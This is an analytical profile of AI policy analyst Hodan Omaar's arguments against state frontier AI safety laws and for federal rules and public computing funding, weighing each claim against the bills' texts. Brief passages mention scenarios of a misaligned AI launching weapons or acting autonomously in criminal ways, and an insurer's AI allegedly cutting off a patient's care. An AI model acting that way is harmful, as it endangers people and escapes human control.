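# Hodan Omaar on State AI Safety Laws and US–China AI Competition

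## Who is Hodan Omaar, and what has she wanted government to do about AI?

Hodan Omaar is an AI policy analyst who worked from 2020 to 2026 at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). She is best known for opposing the AI safety laws that US states have passed or tried to pass, in favor of lighter federal rules, and for arguing in a 2024 report that China would catch up with the United States in AI. She also spent years asking Washington to fund computing power and data, starting well before her arguments with state legislatures.

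According to an event biography, OECD's *Hodan Omaar*, Omaar has an M.A. in economics and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh and held two jobs before ITIF. She was a technology risk consultant in London, where she audited firms' IT security, and a "crypto-economist" in Berlin, where she built a financial model for storing data on a blockchain database. A third-party career profile, The Org's *Hodan Omaar*, names the London employer as Deloitte and says she moved from there to ITIF in March 2020. She was a policy analyst at ITIF in 2021 and a senior policy manager by 2025. Her staff page, ITIF's *Hodan Omaar*, now lists her as a former senior policy manager and mentions no later job. Her newest entry in ITIF's *Publications*, dated April 26, 2026, criticizes Japan's draft code on AI and intellectual property.

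### ITIF and its funders

ITIF was founded in 2006 and calls itself a nonpartisan research institute. Its starting point is that public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation." It professes a "considered faith in markets," but it also lobbies for public research money, worker training and industrial strategy, and counts several federal spending programs among its successes. The Center for Data Innovation, one of ITIF's seven policy centers, covers data and AI. Omaar's mix of public spending and regulatory restraint is close to ITIF's own position.

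Much of ITIF's money comes from companies with a stake in AI policy. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include the AI developers Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and the chip companies NVIDIA, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. One donor is anonymous. ITIF doesn't give the amounts there or say which of its centers the money supports.

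Some of these companies train the models that state safety laws cover, so they would save effort and money if legislators took Omaar's advice. That is a good reason to check her estimates of what a law would cost and to look for considerations she leaves out, but it isn't evidence that a donor shaped any particular article. ITIF claims editorial independence, which outsiders can't easily verify, and companies may give to a think tank because it already agrees with them. The donors also include Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association, which are unlikely to agree with the AI developers about copyright.

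Her proposals don't consistently match donors' interests either. In comments to the White House in March 2025, Omaar (2025) asked for tighter controls on the parts that Chinese chipmakers buy abroad, and one of her examples was high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which Samsung, an ITIF donor, sells. But the public supercomputers she wanted would run on chips and cloud services that other ITIF donors sell. ITIF's funding doesn't determine whether her arguments are right, including any claim that two state laws duplicate each other.

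### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model. Because "highly capable" is too vague for a legal test, the state laws that Omaar criticizes mostly use a compute threshold, a cut-off set by the total number of calculations used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days of nonstop work to reach it. The threshold is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance. But training compute doesn't show how people will use the model, and Omaar thinks most of the risk comes from use. This is the starting point for her opposition to SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

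Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can replace state rules with national ones, or it can block state rules and put little in their place. The House would have done the second with the state AI moratorium, a 2025 proposal to block state regulation of AI for ten years. People who favor preemption usually complain of a "patchwork" of differing state rules that apply to the same company or product.

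Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Omaar told the White House to keep targeted restrictions but to put the global market share of American AI firms first. She argued that China could get around the limits with stockpiled and older chips, which still work well for inference, or running a model after it has been trained. In the same document, she asked for wider controls on components, which is a little hard to reconcile with her doubt that the controls were slowing China much.

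### Light-touch regulation and the Utah sandbox

Omaar favors light-touch regulation over a broad AI law. Government would rely first on existing law and on the regulators who already oversee medicine, banking or transport, and add new rules only where someone has shown a gap. Described this generally, the approach is hard to distinguish from doing nothing. Her clearest worked example is in an article about prescription refills.

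In *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, Omaar (2026) praised Utah's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes specified rules for a limited time. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run the trials. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company can apply if it uses AI and has or wants customers in Utah, and it then negotiates safeguards directly with the office.

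Her example is Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient with a chronic condition goes to a participating pharmacy and scans a QR code. Doctronic's AI system verifies the patient's identity, checks the medication history against a nationwide prescription network and runs a screening. If the request meets the state's safety criteria and the drug is one of roughly 190 low-risk medications, the system authorizes the refill within minutes. The patient avoids waiting for a doctor's office to handle the request, a delay that leads some people to miss doses. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the pilot excludes controlled substances and high-risk drugs.

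Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives or adapts several state laws to allow the pilot. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that the statutes on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing were all written on the assumption that only a licensed human can prescribe. Under a safe harbor, the state promises not to take enforcement action against pharmacists and physicians who rely on the AI's authorizations within the agreed limits. Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's decisions.

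The supervision looks fairly demanding on paper. HIT Consultant (2026) lists enhanced monitoring, mandatory reporting of safety data, fixed conditions for ending the trial, and publication of the findings. The state office is to judge the pilot on adverse events as well as speed, access and cost.

Omaar likes this arrangement mainly because broad restrictions block good tools along with bad ones. A ban on AI in treatment decisions would block a rigorously tested clinical tool as well as a poorly validated chatbot. She also thinks regulators write better rules after watching a system work, because they can target the failures they have seen. The safe harbor and the insurance settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, whereas a ban leaves that unsettled. A trial can also expose faults in the old process, such as an approval step that adds delay without protecting anyone.

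She explicitly argues against outright restrictions, but most of these reasons would apply equally to a general AI law that legislators wrote before seeing the tools in use.

The argument about liability seems to do for medical practice what a test track does for driving, in that someone has agreed in advance who pays.

The article came out on March 20, 2026, about ten weeks after the trade press described the pilot. In it, Omaar names the things Utah can measure but reports no measurements. Utah had shown how a state can set up such a trial, but the article leaves open whether AI refills are safe, which the trial was meant to find out.

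Utah is also a less pure example than the article suggests, because the same 2024 act contains general rules. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* describes provisions on business liability and duties to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, especially in "high-risk" interactions such as those involving health data. Omaar mentions only the office and the sandbox. Someone who favors state AI laws could fairly reply that Utah regulated AI before experimenting with it.

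A more basic limit of the sandbox model is that it works by relaxing existing rules. Medicine has many such rules, and regulators can count errors such as wrong prescription refills. Developers of frontier models face far fewer rules, and the harms that worry safety advocates are rare and very large, so regulators would learn little about those harms from a supervised trial that went a year without incident. The Utah case supports Omaar's position on AI in healthcare much better than her position on frontier safety.

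By March 2026, Utah's office had also approved a pilot for certain dental diagnoses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that in April Kirk Cullimore, the state senator behind the office, was promoting the approach as a federal model. Omaar had backed federal sandboxes the year before, when she welcomed the administration's plans for them in healthcare, energy and agriculture in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*. The White House cited her statement in a press release, according to ITIF's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Meanwhile, Holland & Knight (2026) found that states moved "aggressively" in 2024 and 2025 to pass laws on AI in healthcare and continued into 2026, while Congress had passed nothing significant.

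### Public money for computing power

Omaar wanted the government to do much more for research computing. In *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*, Omaar (2020) found that federal money had shifted toward a few very powerful machines. Between 2010 and 2019, the Department of Energy, which builds those machines, raised its annual spending on high-performance computing from $277 million to $538 million. Over the same period, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which serves the much larger number of researchers with modest needs, cut its annual spending from $325 million to $167 million. Researchers requested more than three times the computing time that NSF could supply.

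She asked Congress for $10 billion over five years, with $500 million a year going to NSF and $1.5 billion a year to the Department of Energy. She wanted new machines to go to states where researchers do a lot of AI work but have little computing power. She reasoned that states that already have the machines are more likely to lack research funding than computing power. She also wanted dedicated support for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, and a category of computing time open to women researchers.

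The following year the government began planning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal effort to give researchers computing power and data. Omaar and Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, submitted detailed advice in the center's *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021). They proposed that Congress create a private nonprofit corporation, modeled on the one that funds public broadcasting. The corporation would pass federal money to local systems at universities and to a shared national research cloud, but would own no computers itself.

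They distinguish between innovation and competitiveness. Research on AI for construction and research on AI for manufacturing both add to innovation, but only the manufacturing research does much for American competitiveness, because manufacturers sell abroad and builders mostly don't. They therefore recommend that a program meant to promote both run separate schemes, with competitive grants of computing time for academics in any field and vouchers for companies whose work fits a national strategy.

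Omaar and Castro opposed attaching extra ethics requirements to AI projects. They argued that other research raises the same ethical questions, so NSF should fix its rules for everyone. They cited a 2017 review in which 30 percent of institutions had no formal plan for training researchers in responsible conduct when inspectors first contacted them. This supports improving the general rules, but it also means that AI researchers would have been relying on a system with large gaps.

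The NAIRR now exists, though not in the form Omaar and Castro proposed. It started as a pilot in 2024, and by mid-2026 NSF counted more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students across all fifty states. NSF leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners, and has invited proposals for an operations center that would make the pilot permanent. It relies on public-private partnership, as Omaar and Castro wanted, but lacks the independent corporation they proposed. Companies have supplied a good part of the resources, including $30 million in support from NVIDIA and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The $2 billion a year Omaar wanted was for all federal research computing, so the sums aren't directly comparable, but she plainly wanted something bigger.

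### Data and public services

Omaar proposed a National Data Foundation in her March 2025 comments to the White House. It would do for datasets what NSF does for research. Britain was planning a National Data Library to organize data that public bodies already hold, but she thought this missed the larger problem that much of the data AI developers need doesn't exist yet or isn't usable. Her foundation would pay to create datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, clean up federal data, and fund privacy tools so that hospitals or companies could share sensitive records safely.

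Two months later, commenting on the federal AI research plan, Omaar (2025) wanted public research into how to safely mix real data with synthetic data, meaning text or images that AI models generate. Developers running short of human-written text can train on synthetic data, but models tend to reproduce common patterns, so rare cases drop out. Models also produce false information, and the errors can compound when another model trains on them. If synthetic data replaces real data entirely, performance collapses. Omaar saw particular promise for synthetic data in medicine, where synthetic patient records could make up for scarce data on rare diseases without exposing private information.

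She also complained more broadly that the research plan concentrated on preventing harm. "Making AI safer does not guarantee it will be usable," she wrote. Her example was a Veterans Health Administration pilot of a chatbot for diabetic patients. If the agency decided that reliability mattered most, it would find dozens of techniques for improving reliability but very little research on which of them matter in practice. Her point is fair, though the research she describes would serve safety as much as adoption.

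Her hardest case also came from healthcare. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle, and his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, allegedly used an AI model to cut off payment for his care too soon. Omaar called it unacceptable to ignore AI systems that harm people like Lokken, but argued that giving up on AI would perpetuate waste in healthcare, where nearly a third of spending goes to administration. She wanted publicly funded research on repairing such AI systems because she doubted that the market would pay for it. One method she recommended uses two neural networks. The first picks out the patient details that may have driven the insurer's decision, and the second checks how well those details explain the model's output. This can reveal a bad reason for a denial, but someone with authority over the insurer still has to act on it, and Omaar said much less about that in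 her comments.

She did want the government to monitor AI once people are using it. In the same comments, she asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that develops tests for AI models, and to shift its focus from checks before release to performance afterwards. She proposed a national database of AI incidents, like the records federal agencies keep of aviation accidents and faulty medical devices, and a second database for vulnerabilities in AI models. She warned that without that evidence, states would keep filling the gap with laws like SB 1047.

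## Why did she oppose California's SB 1047?

Omaar opposed SB 1047 mainly because she thought developers couldn't comply with it in practice and federal agencies were already doing the work better. She didn't deny the dangers. She made her case in ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, published on February 20, 2024, thirteen days after State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. Legislators changed the bill a great deal before the governor vetoed it in September, so some of her objections apply only to the first version.

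### Her view of existential risk

Two months earlier, a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" had asked for her views. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) described three ways that very advanced AI might destroy humanity or permanently limit its potential. A system whose goals don't match human values might launch weapons by accident. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen. Or a system that could assess an enemy's ability to retaliate might upset nuclear deterrence and make war more likely.

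She objected mostly to rhetoric. The phrase "God-like AI," popularized by the investor Ian Hogarth, reminded her of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought halting physics research over the possibility would have been misguided. But she also wrote that experts disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that because policymakers can't know which experts are right, they have to "contend with the potential risks."

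The collider comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, but there is no similar record for machines more capable than people.

Omaar proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to notify if someone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change because she thought AI safety research was too young to support a solid consensus.

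Her institute would have watched for AGI without requiring developers to do anything beforehand, whereas SB 1047 would have required precautions before training began. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024) quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security as arguing that regulators who wait for concrete harms will almost certainly act too late. This disagreement about timing probably explains her opposition better than any disbelief in the risk. She later accepted that catastrophic risk needs federal rules.

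### Which models the bill covered

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to make any of several disasters much easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of similar severity.

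As Omaar described it, the bill covered a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, or one that fell below "the relevant threshold" on a benchmark (a standard performance test) but had "similar general capability." She called the wording of the second criterion "largely unintelligible" because the bill defined none of its terms.

Omaar was largely right on this point, though she left out a clause that makes the wording easier to follow. The 10^26 test also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. With that clause, the capability test seems meant to stop a developer from escaping the law through one low score. But the drafters still hadn't named a benchmark or a threshold. The amended version that the Judiciary Committee analyzed in April doesn't include the capability test, and the committee found even the remaining definition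 unclear because nobody had settled who would choose the benchmarks.

Omaar doesn't dispute the 10^26 figure in her article. Wiener defended it by arguing that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Omaar presented as the better approach, used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

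### Certifying a model before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that could exclude this would certify so under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and avoid most of the bill's other duties. One way to qualify was to determine that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already treated as safe.

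Omaar objected that this meant predicting the performance of a model that didn't exist yet. She quoted a leading academic paper on frontier AI regulation, whose writers conceded that they were not certain even about the capabilities of existing systems.

The Judiciary Committee agreed that prediction was hard, and expected most developers to be unable to certify before training. It didn't think this defeated the bill, because a developer that couldn't certify could still train its model under safeguards. A coalition of industry associations had missed this and claimed that the bill would stop frontier training altogether. Omaar didn't make that mistake, but she didn't mention that the developer would test the model after training and could certify it then, based on the results. The bill therefore depended less on prediction than her article suggests. Supporters also drew the opposite conclusion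 from the same uncertainty, arguing that developers should have to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

Her most alarming claim was that even if developers couldn't have predicted how somebody would later use their model to cause harm, the new agency "could seemingly hold them liable for a felony."

The bill doesn't support this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California requires willfully stating as true something one knows is false. Wiener gave the same answer when investors made a similar claim that summer: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The Frontier Model Division couldn't prosecute anyone either. It would advise the attorney general, who would enforce the bill through civil suits.

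Those suits could bring penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But a certificate protected the developer unless it was unreasonable, meaning that the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. The bill defined these as problems that another developer of a comparable model, or a recognized testing or standards body, had already identified by the time of release, so unforeseeable misuse was excluded.

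Omaar did write "seemingly," and she was reading a bill less than two weeks old. The bill did not explicitly protect good-faith errors until the March version, and then only if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Brookings also mentions a more modest worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the perjury provision, which would have been a better argument than Omaar's.

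### The nine steps

A developer that couldn't certify in advance had to meet nine requirements, which Omaar called "entirely impractical." Three were paperwork: giving the state a copy of its safety protocol, reviewing the protocol every year, and sending in any changes within ten business days. The developer also had to write the protocol, make sure staff followed it, secure the model against theft, and refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Omaar focused on the other two, a shutdown capability and a duty to implement "all covered guidance."

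She described the shutdown requirement as applying to all copies and derivatives of a model. No developer could meet that requirement for an open model, which anyone can download and run. The bill limited the requirement to machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person," and she omitted those words. That wording was poorly drafted, though, because "a person" could mean anyone, and the Judiciary Committee's summary also referred to all copies on all computers. Brookings says the early versions unambiguously required control by the developer, which seems too generous to the drafters.

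Omaar's strongest objection was that the bill would have required developers to implement "all covered guidance." This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Frontier Model Division, other organizations' standards, industry best practices, and practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector." Omaar expected these sources to contradict one another. She overstated the point slightly by writing "any guidance" from NIST where the bill had "applicable guidance," but experts do disagree, and the bill had no rule for choosing between conflicting guidance. Wiener replied that the wording was intentionally open because the field was changing too quickly to list the right guidance in advance. The committee sympathized with this aim but called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted that prosecutors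 would need clear standards as much as developers would.

Supporters answered the charge of impracticality more broadly in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, arguing that many leading developers were already doing similar testing. The Judiciary Committee pointed to voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to test models before release and protect them from theft. This is good evidence that companies could meet the bill's core requirements. It is weaker evidence about the vague parts, since a company can interpret its own voluntary commitment as it likes, but not a statute.

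### Data centers and relocation

Omaar also objected that data centers would have to monitor customers and be ready to shut down those customers' models. Her description was fairly accurate, though the duties applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and internet addresses, check the information every year, and keep its records for seven years. The smallest data center covered by the bill could perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Wiener compared the duty to banks' "know your customer" checks and said it would help keep frontier training away from malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries. Omaar doesn't explain in her article why the burden on data centers would outweigh that benefit.

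Finally, she warned that companies might move to another state or abroad. She offered no evidence, and the bill gave them less reason to move than she implied. It defined a developer as a person who creates, owns or is otherwise responsible for a model, wherever that person is. To escape the law, a company would probably have had to stop doing business in California, a very large market. Senator Scott Wiener's office also stressed, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, that the duties wouldn't apply to startups building less powerful models.

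### The amendments and the veto

Legislators removed the certification route in stages. An intermediate version, which LegiPlex reproduces, made the determination before training optional, and an analysis for the California State Assembly then proposed dropping the exemption that came with it. According to Brookings, the August amendments replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability and the Frontier Model Division with a narrower Board of Frontier Models. They also confined the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls. Developers now had to take "reasonable care," a standard with centuries of case law behind it, and could largely design their own protocols. At the request of the AI company Anthropic, legislators also barred the attorney general from suing until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

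These changes dealt with Omaar's objections about prediction and felonies, and with much of her objection about guidance. The bill still required the written protocol, the shutdown capability and the customer checks. Legislators had also added annual outside audits after the version she criticized. It was also still state legislation, which no amendment could change.

The final bill divided people who shared many hopes for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Representative Nancy Pelosi and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it.

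Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection fits Omaar's general view that most of the risk comes from how people use AI, but her February article had argued mainly that the bill was unworkable. Newsom and Omaar differed most over who should act. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and that a state-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor.

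### What became of the federal work

Omaar thought California's bill was unnecessary even without action by Congress. She rejected Wiener's suggestion that federal action was unlikely, pointing out that the Commerce Department had responded to Biden's executive order by setting up a national AI Safety Institute, and that NIST was consulting on safety standards. She wanted national standards that would override state ones, and she thought California would only "duplicate and convolute" the process.

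The bill overlapped with the federal work partly by design. Developers would have had to follow NIST's guidance, and a risk the federal institute had identified would have counted as foreseeable. But the federal work was much less demanding. The order required companies to report on the training, security and test results of their largest models. The institute, as NIST (2024) described it, developed tests and guidelines. Neither obliged a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Both also depended on the president's support, because Congress hadn't written either into law.

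That support soon ended. CDO Magazine noted that President Trump had already repealed the order when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety. Omaar had asked the administration in March 2025 to keep the institute, so this was a partial success for her, although the office no longer had the policy that had supported it.

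The center also lost its leaders in 2026. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the head of NIST would fill in. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, put the budget at $15 million and considered even that too small for systematic testing.

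The center is still open, and NIST lists new draft guidance from it on evaluating the extra help that AI gives people with a task, open for comment until February 2027. Its name changed after Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "Super Intelligence." According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it uses voluntary agreements with companies to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which SB 1047 also addressed. The safety pact that Trump announced with AI executives in September is also voluntary. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators.

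Omaar couldn't have known who would win the 2024 election, but her claim that federal work made SB 1047 unnecessary was already weak, because a president can revoke an executive order. It looks weaker now. These events arguably strengthen her separate preference for a national law, because a statute would be harder to undo. One bill proposed in 2026, which LawAI analyzed, would write the center into law, move it out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it.

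## Why does she object even to state AI laws whose content she partly likes?

Omaar thinks that rules on catastrophic AI risk have to be national, and that a state does harm by passing them even when the rules are decent. She argued this in an October 2025 article on SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, and again in January 2026 on the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. In May 2025 she had gone further and backed a ten-year halt to state AI regulation.

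### What she likes and dislikes in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law mostly requires disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

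Omaar praised much of this in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*. Incident reports let regulators learn from real failures instead of relying only on checks before release. Whistleblower protection gives employees a legally safe way to report imminent risks. She also liked that companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, because this puts public and market pressure on them without giving a government office all the oversight.

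Her complaints about the content are modest. She argues that the revenue threshold penalizes companies for their size instead of their risk, and that the compute threshold misses capable smaller models. She would replace the compute threshold with capability-based criteria that could change over time. This is reasonable but hard to draft, and she had called the capability test in SB 1047 "largely unintelligible." She wrote that in a federal law, the flaws might not have outweighed the value.

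### Why she thinks state enactment cancels the merits

Omaar mainly argues that other states will borrow California's idea but change the details, as they did with privacy laws, so a company that operates nationally will have to follow every version. Supporters of SB 53 reply that California's rules become national rules in practice, because 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based there. Omaar answers that they confuse where companies have their headquarters with where they operate.

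She is right about headquarters, but that doesn't rebut Brookings's version of the argument, which is that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. She also overstated her case when she wrote that state action on AI safety creates fragmentation "by definition." California was then the only state with such a law, so there were no other state laws for it to conflict with. Whether SB 53 would fragment the market depended on what other states did next.

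She also argued that the law would make a federal deal harder. California's legislators presented SB 53 as a bridge until Congress acts, and the law allows for federal preemption. Omaar called this self-defeating because Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for preemption, would treat California's law as the far-left end of the debate and settle on a position further from it.

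The history of earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that conflicting state laws have often brought Congress to act. Carmakers opposed California's first emissions limits in the 1960s, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. Food manufacturers did much the same over nutrition labels in the late 1980s. In both cases, the industry came to fear many state rules more than one federal rule. But Congress acted in both cases, so we can learn little from them about how often state laws fail to bring federal action. Many states have passed privacy laws, for example, but Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive one.

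Her remaining argument is that states can't compel developers beyond their borders or control how people elsewhere use a model, so only federal regulators could deal with misuse wherever it happens and argue credibly for safeguards abroad. This is convincing on misuse but much less so on developers, because a state can set conditions for doing business there. It also fits badly with her patchwork argument, which assumes that companies must obey every state they operate in. She could have reconciled the two by saying that states can burden an outside company with paperwork but can't investigate it properly.

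Fu and Phillips-Robins offer better support for her conclusion. They think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, because the market is national and the federal government has been building expertise that states lack. But they also found in September 2025 that states had not produced the feared chaos of conflicting rules.

### New York's RAISE Act as a test case

Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Hochul said the law brought the country closer to a unified approach. Omaar replied in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* that a law almost the same as California's creates "a death by a thousand cuts."

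She relied on three differences: a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a duty to name every owner of 5 percent or more of the company, and fees to fund the regulator. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the final text with SB 53, broadly confirms all three, although it refers to "certain beneficial owners" without giving a percentage.

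| Duty | California | New York | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Disclose ownership | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | File in New York |
| Pay a fee toward the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Pay New York |
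| Give staff an anonymous reporting channel | Yes, for large developers | No | Keep California's channel |

Omaar left out the 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, which is the same in both laws, although she had mentioned California's in October. The omission makes the laws look further apart than they are. She also listed whistleblower protection among the features they share, but New York's legislators had removed that section. She ended by complaining of "a different set of thresholds," although she had explained earlier in the article that both states use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

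She could have made a better argument. According to Cooley, New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, but California gave its agency no similar power. The two laws could therefore diverge without another vote in either legislature.

How much this matters depends on whether a company can meet all the duties at once. A company with one deadline of 15 days and another of 72 hours can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. It could not obey both if California required it to publish a test result that New York required it to keep secret. Cooley lists no such conflict and considers a single compliance program feasible.

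So Omaar objects mainly to the cost, because companies will file similar documents with two regulators and pay one of them a fee. She calls this a "compliance tax" that takes money from safety research, but she doesn't estimate how much. The large developers that must file the ownership statements and pay the fee each take in more than $500 million a year. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 no company has had to comply with both laws. Both would let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one existed.

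Omaar posed a dilemma as well. If New York is right to want faster reports, California's law is inadequate, and if California is right, New York's change is unnecessary. This assumes that somebody already knows the right deadline. If nobody does, letting two states try different deadlines is one way to find out, and she likes Utah's sandbox for roughly that reason. (The experiment would admittedly teach very little if every company simply followed the shorter deadline.)

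She also feared that writing provisional judgments into state law would make them hard to change. But New York's legislators revised their law within about three months of its first signing. They dropped a required outside audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and they copied their definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's. That is much closer to cloning than she had predicted in October.

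### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the state AI moratorium in their 2025 budget bill. As the House committee took up the text, Omaar issued a statement, *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, that called restraint the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact. She pointed to more than a thousand AI bills introduced in the states that year. She argued that a pause would give Congress time to set a national direction, and that existing laws were flexible enough to govern AI in the meantime.

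Existing law covers a lot. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, list consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law among the rules that would have stayed in force, provided that states applied them to AI as they do to other technologies. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they don't generally require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a model that nearly caused a disaster. Five months later Omaar called incident reporting "vital," which is hard to reconcile with leaving the matter to existing law for up to ten years. Perhaps she always expected Congress to fill the gap sooner, but the moratorium didn't require it to.

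That was unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress rarely overrides state law without supplying a federal rule, and they cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress can't do so unless it also regulates the private actors involved. Frazier and Thierer point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, because it blocked certain state taxes and put few federal rules in their place. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, replies that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, whereas the moratorium affected hiring, housing, healthcare and elections. It also objects to the moratorium's length, because ten years earlier nobody had built a large language model.

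The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's critics. Senator Marsha Blackburn had co-sponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it because she thought it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. The margin probably overstates opposition to preemption in general. Even the Center for American Progress, which fought the moratorium, attributes its defeat to how its sponsors drafted it to fit the rules for budget bills.

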